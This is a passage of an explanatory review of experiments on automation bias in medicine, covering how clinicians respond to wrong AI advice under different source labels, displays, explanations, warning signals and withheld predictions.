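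Sivaraman and colleagues would first decide which behaviour matters, then build the most realistic setting to measure it in. Radiologists could write their diagnoses in free text, as they do for real patients, instead of accepting or rejecting a label. Researchers could simulate conversations with patients and colleagues, and measure how the AI affects later tasks and the clinician's final goal. They could also look for unplanned benefits, such as doctors using an AI's explanation to talk to a patient. Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of trust and reliance where these suit the task, but would not expect results for an AI used as an assistant to apply to one used as an alarm.

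Some experiments find automation bias and others find little or none. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) think this may also be because the studies are unrealistic, with vague task descriptions, tasks that lack a real context and too few tests with intended users.

These criticisms are good reasons to measure more than reliance, but wrong decisions are still worth counting. A patient's recovery depends on much besides one piece of advice, so it would be hard to tell from recovery alone whether the advice, the screen or the doctor's habits had made the difference. Jackson and colleagues recommend measuring clinicians' attitudes, what they do with the advice, and the accuracy of the clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together. Only five of their 45 studies measured attitudes, actions and performance, and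 only two took place in real clinics.

Planting errors in the care of real patients would be unethical, but a hospital could randomly assign its doctors to different interfaces and study the errors the AI makes on its own. Later test results would show where the AI had been wrong, and the hospital could then compare how often doctors using each interface followed the wrong advice and what happened to their patients.

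## Whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine

The name "automation bias" implies that machines mislead people in a way that other advisers do not. Researchers can test this by giving doctors the same wrong advice and telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a colleague. If both groups follow it equally often, the harm comes from bad information, as Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu suspect. Doctors might also follow the advice less often when they think it came from an AI. Their distrust would then lead them to reject some good advice as well as some wrong advice.

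### The same advice under two labels

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *Do as AI say* with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician reviewed the same eight cases online. Each case had a chest X-ray, a short clinical history and advice that listed findings and named a primary diagnosis. The advice was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two, chosen at random for each physician. The inaccurate advice included findings that would support the wrong diagnosis, and six radiologists helped check that it was plausible.

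Human experts wrote all of the advice. Some physicians read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both advisers were described as having a record "on par with experts in the field", and each physician saw only one of the two labels. The physicians answered four questions about the quality of the advice on scales from 1 to 7, then accepted the suggested diagnosis or replaced it with their own.

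| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency medicine physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in quality rating when the advice was inaccurate | 1.00 points | 0.40 points |
| Fall in quality rating with the AI label | 0.53 points | 0.22 points (not statistically significant) |
| Correct decisions with accurate advice | about 90% | about 75% |
| Correct decisions with inaccurate advice | about 50% | about 38% |
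| Effect of the label on correct decisions | not statistically significant | not statistically significant |

(The percentages for inaccurate advice follow from the shares of physicians who rejected both, one or neither of their two wrong diagnoses. Adding the reported gaps of 40.1 and 37.5 points gives the percentages for accurate advice.)

Radiologists and other physicians both made far more mistakes when the advice was inaccurate, and labelling it as coming from a machine made no clear difference to either group. Radiologists were better at recognising bad advice and thought less of advice labelled as a machine's, but they still accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses.

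Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever diagnosis the physician gave instead, so their accuracy score measures agreement with accurate advice and disagreement with inaccurate advice. If physicians deferred more to machines than to colleagues, labeling the advice as a machine's would raise their scores on the six accurate cases and lower them on the two inaccurate ones. This would appear as an interaction between the label and the accuracy of the advice, which was not significant for the radiologists (p = 0.39) or for the other physicians (p = 0.11).

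That doesn't prove the labels were equivalent. Each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses, so the difference between labels in those cases has a wide margin of error, roughly 12 or 13 percentage points in each group if equal numbers saw each label. The experiment would probably have missed a true difference of ten points. The result rules out a label effect anywhere near as large as the 40-point gap between accurate and inaccurate advice, but not a modest effect in either direction.

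Nobody read the X-rays without advice, but this missing baseline matters little for comparing the labels. The two groups were similar and read the same cases, so they would presumably have made about the same number of mistakes without advice. Any difference in their errors would therefore also be a difference in excess error.

The content of the advice had a clearer effect than its supposed source. Wrong advice was especially harmful on two X-rays where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places that X-ray readers are known to overlook. A physician who doesn't think to check there has no observation of their own to weigh against the advice, whoever gave it.

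Gaube and colleagues also emphasise how much individual physicians differed. Among radiologists, 27.5 percent accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28.3 percent rejected both. But if every radiologist had had an even chance of accepting each one, about 25 percent would have accepted both and about 25 percent would have rejected both. The figures for the other physicians, 41.7 and 17.3 percent, are also close to what chance would produce. This may be why none of the personal characteristics the investigators measured predicted who was susceptible.

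### Distrust that does not reach the decision

The radiologists rated identically worded advice half a point lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, so they were reacting to the label. Yet they didn't reject the AI's diagnoses noticeably more often. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to change a decision, or that the ratings didn't reflect what the radiologists thought. Perhaps some of them gave the answer they felt a radiologist should give.

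Trust ratings and decisions also diverged in an experiment with no human adviser, which suggests that clinicians can doubt a recommendation and still accept it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject AI recommendations on 21 written cases each. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but accepted half of them (374 of 748), even though 11 of the 21 recommendations were wrong and the investigators told them after every case whether the AI had been right.

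Much of the research comparing human and AI sources measures only people's opinions of the advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, a 2026 experiment outside medicine, people who could see the source rated a human expert's advice as more useful than an AI's, by 0.28 points out of seven. The difference disappeared when the source was hidden. In the survey experiment *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), participants read health advice that supposedly came from a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The source explained only about 3 percent of the variation in how credible they found the advice. It explained even less, about 1 percent, of the variation in whether they thought the person in the scenario should take the advice, which is the judgment closer to a decision.

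In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, a 2025 study, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists judged psychological advice without knowing who had written it. They could not tell AI advice from expert advice, but 93.55 percent preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. Since they were guessing, they may have decided which answer they liked and then credited it to the expert, in which case their preference would not show distrust of AI. Gaube's experiment avoids this problem because the investigators chose how to label the source of the advice.

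Training physicians to be as sceptical of AI as these radiologists were might lower their opinion of the software without changing how they use its advice.

### An AI as the consulting specialist

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* reported in October 2026 that internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from a human specialist, which fits the nearly equal rates at which they adopted the two. The internal and emergency medicine physicians in Gaube's experiment had not rated the AI significantly lower either. Only the radiologists had, and they were judging a machine that did their own job. The newer result therefore does not necessarily mean that doctors have come to trust AI more since 2021.

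It is unclear whether any of the consultation advice was wrong. If all of it was sound, the study shows that doctors accept good advice equally readily from either source, but provides little evidence of how they would treat bad advice. Even if some was wrong, an equal overall rate could hide a difference. Suppose doctors receive 80 sound and 20 unsound recommendations from each source. They adopt 64 sound and 12 unsound recommendations from the AI, and 70 sound and 6 unsound ones from the specialist. They adopt 76 from each source, but follow the AI's bad advice twice as often.

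*Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, a 2026 study of physicians who evaluated language models' answers to difficult medical questions, has a similar gap. The physicians' median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 whether or not they knew a model had written the answer. Because a physician can be satisfied with a wrong answer, this result concerns attitudes to the source, not the ability to catch its errors.

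### Experiments that find distrust

Other experiments have found that clinicians prefer human advice. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, three compared how readily clinicians accepted advice from humans and AI. In two of them, clinicians accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a human. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to negative attitudes towards AI, but the studies inferred those attitudes from the same acceptance rates, so the explanation adds little. Still, the finding counts against the view that doctors are especially prone to obey machines. If the preference extends to wrong advice, labelling advice as AI-generated would reduce commission errors.

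People can also show distrust by hesitating. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), 46 people recruited online looked at X-rays of limbs and agreed or disagreed with advice on whether a bone was broken. Each person saw 196 images twice, once with advice supposedly from an AI and once with advice supposedly from other participants. The advice was right about two-thirds of the time. People agreed with 82 percent of the correct advice and 26 percent of the incorrect advice. They caught most of the errors partly because the investigators had chosen the fractures that were easiest to see. The supposed source made no detectable difference to either rate, but people took 90 milliseconds longer to respond when they were told the advice came from an AI.

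To explain the delay, van Maanen and colleagues used a mathematical model of decision-making in which evidence for agreeing and evidence for disagreeing build up separately until one reaches a threshold and the person answers. Evidence builds up faster when the case is convincing, and the threshold is higher when the person is cautious. The model fitted the response times best when the threshold was higher for the AI's advice than for human advice but evidence built up at the same rate. In other words, people wanted slightly more evidence before agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, but they didn't start out inclined to disagree with it.

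The delay persisted in a second experiment, in which the human advisers were supposedly expert radiologists. This is some evidence that people are more careful with machines. However, a coding error in the first experiment made the AI's advice correct 64 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the human advice, so a little extra caution may have been justified. The participants were also laypeople making hundreds of quick judgements. For a doctor, an extra tenth of a second would prevent few mistakes unless it led to a second look at the image.

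Experienced clinicians sometimes reject correct AI advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), found that examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16 percent of cases. Experienced examiners were the most reluctant, and the study suggests algorithm aversion, a dislike of advice from algorithms, as a possible reason. But people also often give a human adviser's opinion less weight than their own. Showing that the examiners distrusted machines in particular would require evidence that they would have accepted the same indications from a colleague. Tests for excessive deference to AI need the same comparison with human advice.

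Some experiments outside medicine have found that people instead prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. Gaube and colleagues cite one in which the preference was weaker among people with expertise in the task. None of the medical experiments discussed here shows clinicians following wrong advice more often because they believe a machine produced it, so the evidence to date favours the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu over the idea that the machine label itself misleads.

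### What a label leaves out

Equal effects fit both views. The same false information did similar damage under either name, as expected if wrong advice is the main cause. But CHEST-AI and Dr. Johnson also had the same interface, with identical text beside the X-ray from the start, and if that format discourages checking, it should do so whoever is named as the author. The result counts mainly against the explanation that physicians follow a computer because they think it has better judgement. Mosier and colleagues also favoured format over the computer's authority as the explanation for the engine-fire experiment.

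Labelling advice as coming from a machine also doesn't reproduce how often a machine gives it. Suppose a doctor asks a colleague about 50 scans out of 1,000, while an AI comments on all 1,000. Each adviser is wrong one time in ten, and wrong advice from either raises the doctor's error rate by 40 percentage points. The colleague's five wrong opinions then cause two extra errors, while the AI's 100 wrong comments cause 40. Automation could therefore be a much larger source of error in a hospital than colleagues' advice, even if each piece of wrong advice did the same harm. The AI also gives 20 times as much correct advice, so these extra errors alone don't justify switching it off.

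Doctors also come to trust a machine through constant use. A doctor who has seen a program get several hundred scans right may stop checking the next one. Doctors can come to trust a colleague this much too, but rarely because the colleague has commented on every scan. Gaube and colleagues described both advisers as equal to experts, which removed any difference in reputation. This was necessary for a fair comparison, but it excluded one of the main reasons a doctor might defer to an AI, and eight cases on a website were too few to build up that kind of trust.

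Human advice normally has a different interface. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually consult a colleague after an initial review of the case, whereas an AI's answer may appear before they have looked at it. Physicians can also question a colleague, who may hesitate, ask for another test or admit to being unsure, but Dr. Johnson could not be questioned or respond in these ways. *In AI we trust*, a 2026 commentary, observes that physicians rely heavily on specialist consultations even though much of the information is already available to them in guidelines and reference works. This suggests that consultations do more than deliver facts.

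A better test would vary the source of the advice and its form separately. Some doctors would receive a written opinion and others could question the adviser, and half of each group would believe the adviser was an AI. If conversation helped doctors catch errors equally well whether they thought the adviser was an AI or a human, hospitals could get that benefit by letting doctors question an AI, without persuading them to trust machines less. But conversation might also make a wrong adviser more persuasive, since a fluent defence of a mistake can remove doubts that a diagnosis alone would have left.

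## Changing the display while the errors stay the same

Gaube and colleagues changed only the name of the adviser. Other researchers have kept the AI's mistakes the same and shown doctors an explanation, a warning or a box around a suspicious area alongside the advice.

### Ninety X-rays read four times

In the most direct of these tests, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays came from patients with lung cancer. The radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Declining a scan for a patient with cancer counted as a false negative, and requesting one for a patient without cancer as a false positive.

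The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and an experimenter read the result aloud over a video call. One of the investigators had chosen all the results, which were identical in the three sessions, but the radiologists believed they came from a different AI program each time. The results were right for 78 X-rays and wrong for 12, with four cancers labeled normal and eight cancer-free X-rays labeled abnormal.

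Only the handling of the results changed. In one session the investigators said they would keep the AI's results on file, and in another that they would delete them. In the last session they again said they would keep the results, and drew a box around the suspicious area whenever the result was "Abnormal". One radiologist doubted the cover story and had not noticed the instruction about keeping or deleting results, so the analysis covers the other five.

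| Errors on the 12 X-rays with wrong advice | No AI | Results kept, no box | Results deleted, no box | Results kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives (4 cancers called normal) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| False positives (8 cancer-free X-rays called abnormal) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Wrong advice raised both kinds of error in every version. The increase over the baseline was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons, the exception being false positives with the box (p = 0.052). An older mammography study that Bernstein and colleagues cite found an effect of similar size. Readers without a computer aid recognised 46 percent of a set of cancers, while readers whose aid had missed those cancers recognised 21 percent.

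### How much of the harm the box removed

When the results were kept on file and no box was shown, wrong advice raised the false-negative rate by 30.3 percentage points, from 2.7 to 33.0 percent, and the false-positive rate by 34.6 points. Showing the box cut the increase in false negatives by 12.3 points, or 41 percent, and the increase in false positives by 5.5 points, or 16 percent. Deleting the results cut the increase in false negatives by 21 percent and the increase in false positives by 16 percent.

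Most of the harm therefore remained after both changes. Even with the box, the radiologists missed about one in five of the cancers that the AI had called normal, compared with almost none when they worked alone. These results come from one box and one instruction, and a better design might remove more of the harm.

The box significantly reduced false negatives (p = 0.04) but not false positives (p = 0.19). Deleting the results did the opposite, significantly reducing false positives (p = 0.03) but not false negatives (p = 0.13). It would be a mistake to conclude that each change works on a different kind of error, because the numbers are tiny. Five radiologists reading four X-rays made only 20 decisions per session, so the fall from 33.0 to 20.7 percent amounts to two or three decisions. The fall of 5.5 points in false positives amounts to about two decisions out of 40. (The percentages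 are estimates from a statistical model, so they don't correspond exactly to whole decisions.)

The reduction in false negatives is also hard to explain. The box appeared only when the AI's result was "Abnormal", so the X-rays of the four cancers that the AI had called normal looked the same in sessions with and without boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other X-rays, leaving the radiologists more attention for the ones marked normal. That is possible, but the study did not measure effort or attention.

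The order of the sessions is another possible explanation. The session without AI always came first and the one with the box always came last, because a box would have shown the radiologists where to look in later sessions. By then they had already read every X-ray three times. Practice may have helped them find the cancers, although the sessions were almost four months apart on average. Repetition could also have reduced the box's benefit, since three supposedly different programs had given the same wrong answer. The comparison between keeping and deleting the results is less affected by order, because three of the five radiologists had one version first and two had the other.

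When the AI correctly reported a cancer, radiologists requested a follow-up scan more often with the box than without it. The box therefore did not work by making them distrust the AI in general, since that would have led to fewer requests.

No session combined the box with deleted results, so their combined effect is unknown. If the two benefits added up, false negatives would fall to about 14 percent. If both changes prevented the same mistakes, the combination would do no better than the box alone.

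Deleting the results changed nothing on the image. It presumably worked because a doctor may fear having a disagreement with the AI on record. Bernstein and colleagues think the effect would be larger in a hospital, where a mistake can have legal consequences. But the experiment could also have exaggerated the effect, because the experimenter drew attention to the instruction when reading out the results, which hospital software would not normally do.

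### Heatmaps and a biased model

A box marks where an AI has found something in an image. A heatmap colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's conclusion, so that a doctor can judge whether that conclusion had a good basis. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues included heatmaps in their 2023 JAMA trial, which showed 457 clinicians a standard and a biased AI model.

The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that they worked in 13 US states and each saw six AI predictions. They had to decide whether patients with acute (sudden) respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not.

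The investigators trained the biased models to rely on the wrong features. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. On these patients' X-rays, the heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs that revealed age, such as low-density bones. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so a clinician who understood the heatmap had an obvious reason to reject the prediction.

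The heatmaps did not prevent the biased models from lowering clinicians' accuracy. With the standard model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them, a difference of 1.5 points. Replacing the standard model with a biased one, without heatmaps in either case, lowered accuracy by 14.2 points, so the quality of the advice had about nine times the effect of the heatmaps. Compared with the clinicians' unaided accuracy, the drop was 11.3 points, still more than seven times the effect of the heatmaps.

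The ratio applies to severely biased models and to heatmaps, which are fairly cryptic explanations. A heatmap can highlight a patient's spine, but the clinician must work out that the spine reveals age and that the model wrongly based its pneumonia diagnosis on age. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. A plain statement that the prediction was based on the patient's age might have worked better, but the trial did not include one.

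Some clinicians accepted the diagnosis even though the basis shown on the screen was irrelevant to it. This is a problem for regulators who hope that clinicians will catch errors if they can review the basis for a recommendation. Heatmaps may also add little when the AI's advice is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with an AI's predictions and to 88.5 percent when heatmaps were added, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

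### Written explanations and skin disease

Written explanations are easier to understand than heatmaps, but they can be more persuasive. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared the two. In the study, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without AI, and the AI was right on ten.

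Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four displays, all of which showed the AI's prediction. One added only the AI's level of confidence, and the others added a heatmap, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a large language model. Because the same image-reading model made the predictions for every display, the experiment changed the presentation while keeping the errors the same.

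| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The written explanation seems to have increased reliance without helping people judge when to rely on the AI. Its effect was not statistically significant for either type of prediction separately (p = 0.108 for wrong ones), but it significantly widened the gap between outcomes for right and wrong predictions, from about 23 points to about 35.

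This is unsurprising given how the explanations were produced. Xu and colleagues gave the language model the photograph and the image-reading model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that diagnosis rather than make its own. They told it to list only features it was certain of and to say nothing else. In one case the image-reading model had mistaken an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, so a layperson would find this convincing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. Asking the model for evidence against the diagnosis as well might have had a different effect.

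Despite the extra harm, overall diagnostic accuracy rose by 7.7 points for people who saw written explanations, compared with 4.8 points for people who saw only the prediction and its confidence. The explanations helped on average because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with showing only the prediction and confidence, adding an explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, explanations would improve the average result whenever the AI was right more than about 58 percent of the time. However, average accuracy is a poor guide to safety, because mistaking a melanoma for a mole is much worse than the reverse.

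In the study described in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, replacing a right prediction with a wrong one shifted the change in accuracy by 23 points when the screen showed only the prediction and its confidence. Adding a written explanation shifted it by 5 to 7 points. These figures do not support Xu's statement to Zewe, in the same article, that "how we present a recommendation matters as much as whether it's correct".

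### Whether the physicians were really resilient

In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the same four kinds of display but a harder task, which was to name the skin disease in a photograph in their own words, with up to three guesses. Wrong predictions changed the accuracy of their first guess by about two points at most, whichever display they had. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors.

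Without AI, the physicians' first guess was right only 11.5 percent of the time, so they had very little accuracy to lose. If the rate was similar on the photographs that the AI got wrong, following the AI every time could have lowered accuracy by only 11.5 points. Switching from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis would not have changed a physician's accuracy. Measuring how often physicians switched to the AI's answer would be a better test of resistance.

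Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which removes the difference in difficulty between the two experiments. They called participants deferential if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. More students than physicians met this definition, even after statistical adjustment. But the definition doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 percent of the time would get two photographs wrong 78 percent of the time, and could easily be labelled deferential.

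There is still good reason to expect expertise to matter. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu said that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced users the explanation may become part of the evidence. A dermatologist who reads that a mole is asymmetrical can look at it and disagree, but a layperson may not know how much asymmetry is normal.

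DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the physicians gained 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 points with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their confidence was more closely correlated with their accuracy when they had written explanations (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). This could matter for patients, because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

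### A list or a line of reasoning

A model can explain its own diagnosis in different formats. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The other groups saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

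Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. A single diagnosis raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes.

Step-by-step reasoning made radiologists no better at rejecting GPT-4's wrong diagnoses than a single diagnosis did. They gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 in 30.4 percent of cases when they saw its reasoning, and in 25.0 or 30.6 percent when they saw a single diagnosis, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. With step-by-step reasoning, they followed correct advice at least as often as with a single diagnosis, and clearly more often than when the single diagnosis came with an explanation containing errors (94.0 percent compared with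 81.2). Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may also have come from radiologists finding the right diagnosis more often after rejecting a wrong one.

GPT-4's accuracy differed across the three formats. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer, and GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80 percent of cases with reasoning and 75 percent without. When it gave a list, its first diagnosis was right in 65 percent. Radiologists who saw lists therefore saw a wrong first answer in seven of 20 cases, compared with four for those who saw step-by-step reasoning. Three extra wrong answers could lower a group's score by several points even if the format had no effect on the radiologists.

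When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the radiologists given step-by-step reasoning still did better than the other two groups. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. Accuracy there was 94.0 percent with reasoning, 95.8 percent with a list and 89.6 percent with a single diagnosis. With scores that high, GPT-4 was probably right on nearly all of those cases, so this comparison shows little about how radiologists handle wrong advice.

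With the list of five, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the first item in 63 to 80 percent of cases, more than twice as often as with the other formats. In three of the seven cases in which the first item was wrong, the correct diagnosis was further down the list. These results conflict with the FDA's 2022 warning about single answers.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of others. This is plausible, but it would not explain why doctors prefer a wrong first item to a correct one lower down. The ranking may explain that preference, because it shows which diagnosis GPT-4 rated most likely. The comparison also has no baseline. The wrong answers at the top of the lists may have been more tempting than those in the other formats, and some radiologists in the control group may have given the same ones.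 An experiment could settle this by using GPT-4 to generate one list of diagnoses per case, then showing some doctors the whole list and others only the first item.

### Warning signals

In a trial posted in June 2026, Qazi's team tested warning signals that showed doctors how doubtful each recommendation was. All 72 doctors could consult the same prepared ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations on six written cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Only half of the doctors saw the signals.

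According to the *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* registration, doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top of the panel and a traffic light beside each recommendation. The light's color depended on the average confidence that three language models had in the recommendation. It was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent. For example, if the usual accuracy was 90 percent, an average confidence of 85 percent would produce a red light and 95 percent an orange one.

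*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14.0 points. If the errors lowered scores by about as much in both trials, the signals recovered a little over half of the loss. That estimate is very rough, because the confidence interval runs from a tenth of the loss to nearly all of it and the two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT.

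Scores rose while the recommendations stayed the same, but the traffic light also gave doctors new information about which recommendations were likely to be wrong. This complicates what looks like the best result for the interface view. Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a red light appears on 70 of those 100 and on 90 of the 900 where it is right. Then 44 percent of the 160 recommendations with a red light are wrong, compared with fewer than 4 percent of the rest. A doctor with time to check only 160 cases carefully would know which ones to choose.

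The information came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The first two are made by companies other than ChatGPT's, so the light was partly a second and third opinion. GPT-5.1 was rating advice labelled with its own name, although the investigators had altered half of it. The gain therefore combines the effects of a more visible warning and extra AI judgements. By contrast, ChatGPT's overall accuracy was the same number for every case, so it could encourage general caution but not identify a particular error.

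Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. If an investigator makes a sound recommendation unsound, a capable model may notice that it no longer fits the patient. A model's own mistakes could be harder to catch, because models trained on similar material can share misconceptions. All three models might then be confident in a wrong answer, and a green light would make the answer more persuasive.

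The score covered all six cases, so some of the gain may have come from the three with sound advice. An orange or green light could have encouraged doctors to accept a correct recommendation they would otherwise have doubted. That would still be useful, but it would not reduce automation bias. Separate scores for sound and unsound recommendations would distinguish the two effects.

Two more groups would help separate the effect of the information from the effect of its display. One group could see the three models' confidence ratings as plain numbers in a line of text. If these doctors did as well as those who saw traffic lights, the benefit would come from the information, and if they did worse, the colours would have added something. The other group could see an orange light on every case, which would show whether a warning helps when it carries no information about the case. If most of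 the benefit came from the information, a hospital could use the same ratings to withhold doubtful advice altogether.

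## Changing whether and when the advice is shown

Hiding an AI's doubtful advice changes the interface without changing the AI's conclusions. It also reduces the amount of wrong advice that clinicians see, so both sides of the dispute can cite any improvement as evidence. Suppose an AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans and the software hides 70 of those wrong answers. Supporters of the wrong-advice view would say that clinicians made fewer mistakes because they saw 30 wrong answers instead of 100, just as they would with a more accurate AI. Supporters of the interface view would reply that the AI was no better and that a change to the screen prevented the mistakes.

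In selective prediction, a system withholds its advice when that advice is likely to be wrong. An experiment can partly separate the two explanations by comparing clinicians whose AI withholds its advice with clinicians who have no AI. If wrong advice causes all the harm, the two groups should do equally well. If the clinicians whose AI withholds its advice do worse, something about the display must also be causing errors.

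### Withholding the wrong answers

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with 259 US clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. As in the team's heatmap trial, the patients had acute respiratory failure, and each could have more than one of the three diseases the AI looked for. Each disease has its own treatment, so clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient. The AI gave a score from 0 to 100 for each disease, and the system could hide one score while showing the other two.

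Each clinician treated nine patients in written cases based on real ones, the first three without AI. For the other six, the investigators randomly assigned clinicians to see either all the system's scores or only those it did not withhold. The screen showed "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld score. Three of the six patients had at least one score the system could withhold.

The investigators used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. About one in nine of the scores they hid were correct, which they included because a real system would sometimes hide good advice. No hospital could choose this accurately, so the experiment shows how clinicians respond to hidden advice but not how well software can decide what to hide.

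| Treatment decisions on which the AI was mostly wrong | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives (treating a disease the patient did not have) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives (not treating a disease the patient had) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing the wrong scores lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them recovered 5 of those points. The remaining 7-point gap was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI condition with the baseline but not with the other, so they did not test whether the 5-point recovery was significant.

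Overall accuracy improved because withholding the scores eliminated almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment. It did not reduce missed treatment, which was significantly more common than without AI and about as common as when clinicians saw the wrong scores. Higher accuracy might therefore not mean better care, since, as Jabbour and colleagues point out, missing a needed treatment may be more harmful for these patients than giving an unnecessary one.

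### Why a missing score may reassure

A hypothetical patient has both heart failure and pneumonia. The screen shows a high score for heart failure, a low score for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and a message that the model defers on pneumonia. The doctor prescribes drugs for the heart failure, which seems to explain the breathlessness, but makes an omission error by not prescribing antibiotics.

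Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for such mistakes. The doctor may take the missing score to mean that the AI found no pneumonia, much as people assume there is no fire when a smoke alarm is quiet. Or heart failure may come to mind more easily because the screen shows a score for it. The investigators had tried to prevent the first mistake by requiring clinicians, before continuing, to select a statement that the AI "may or may not believe" the patient had the condition. But a doctor can answer a quiz correctly and still feel reassured by a missing score later, when treating a patient.

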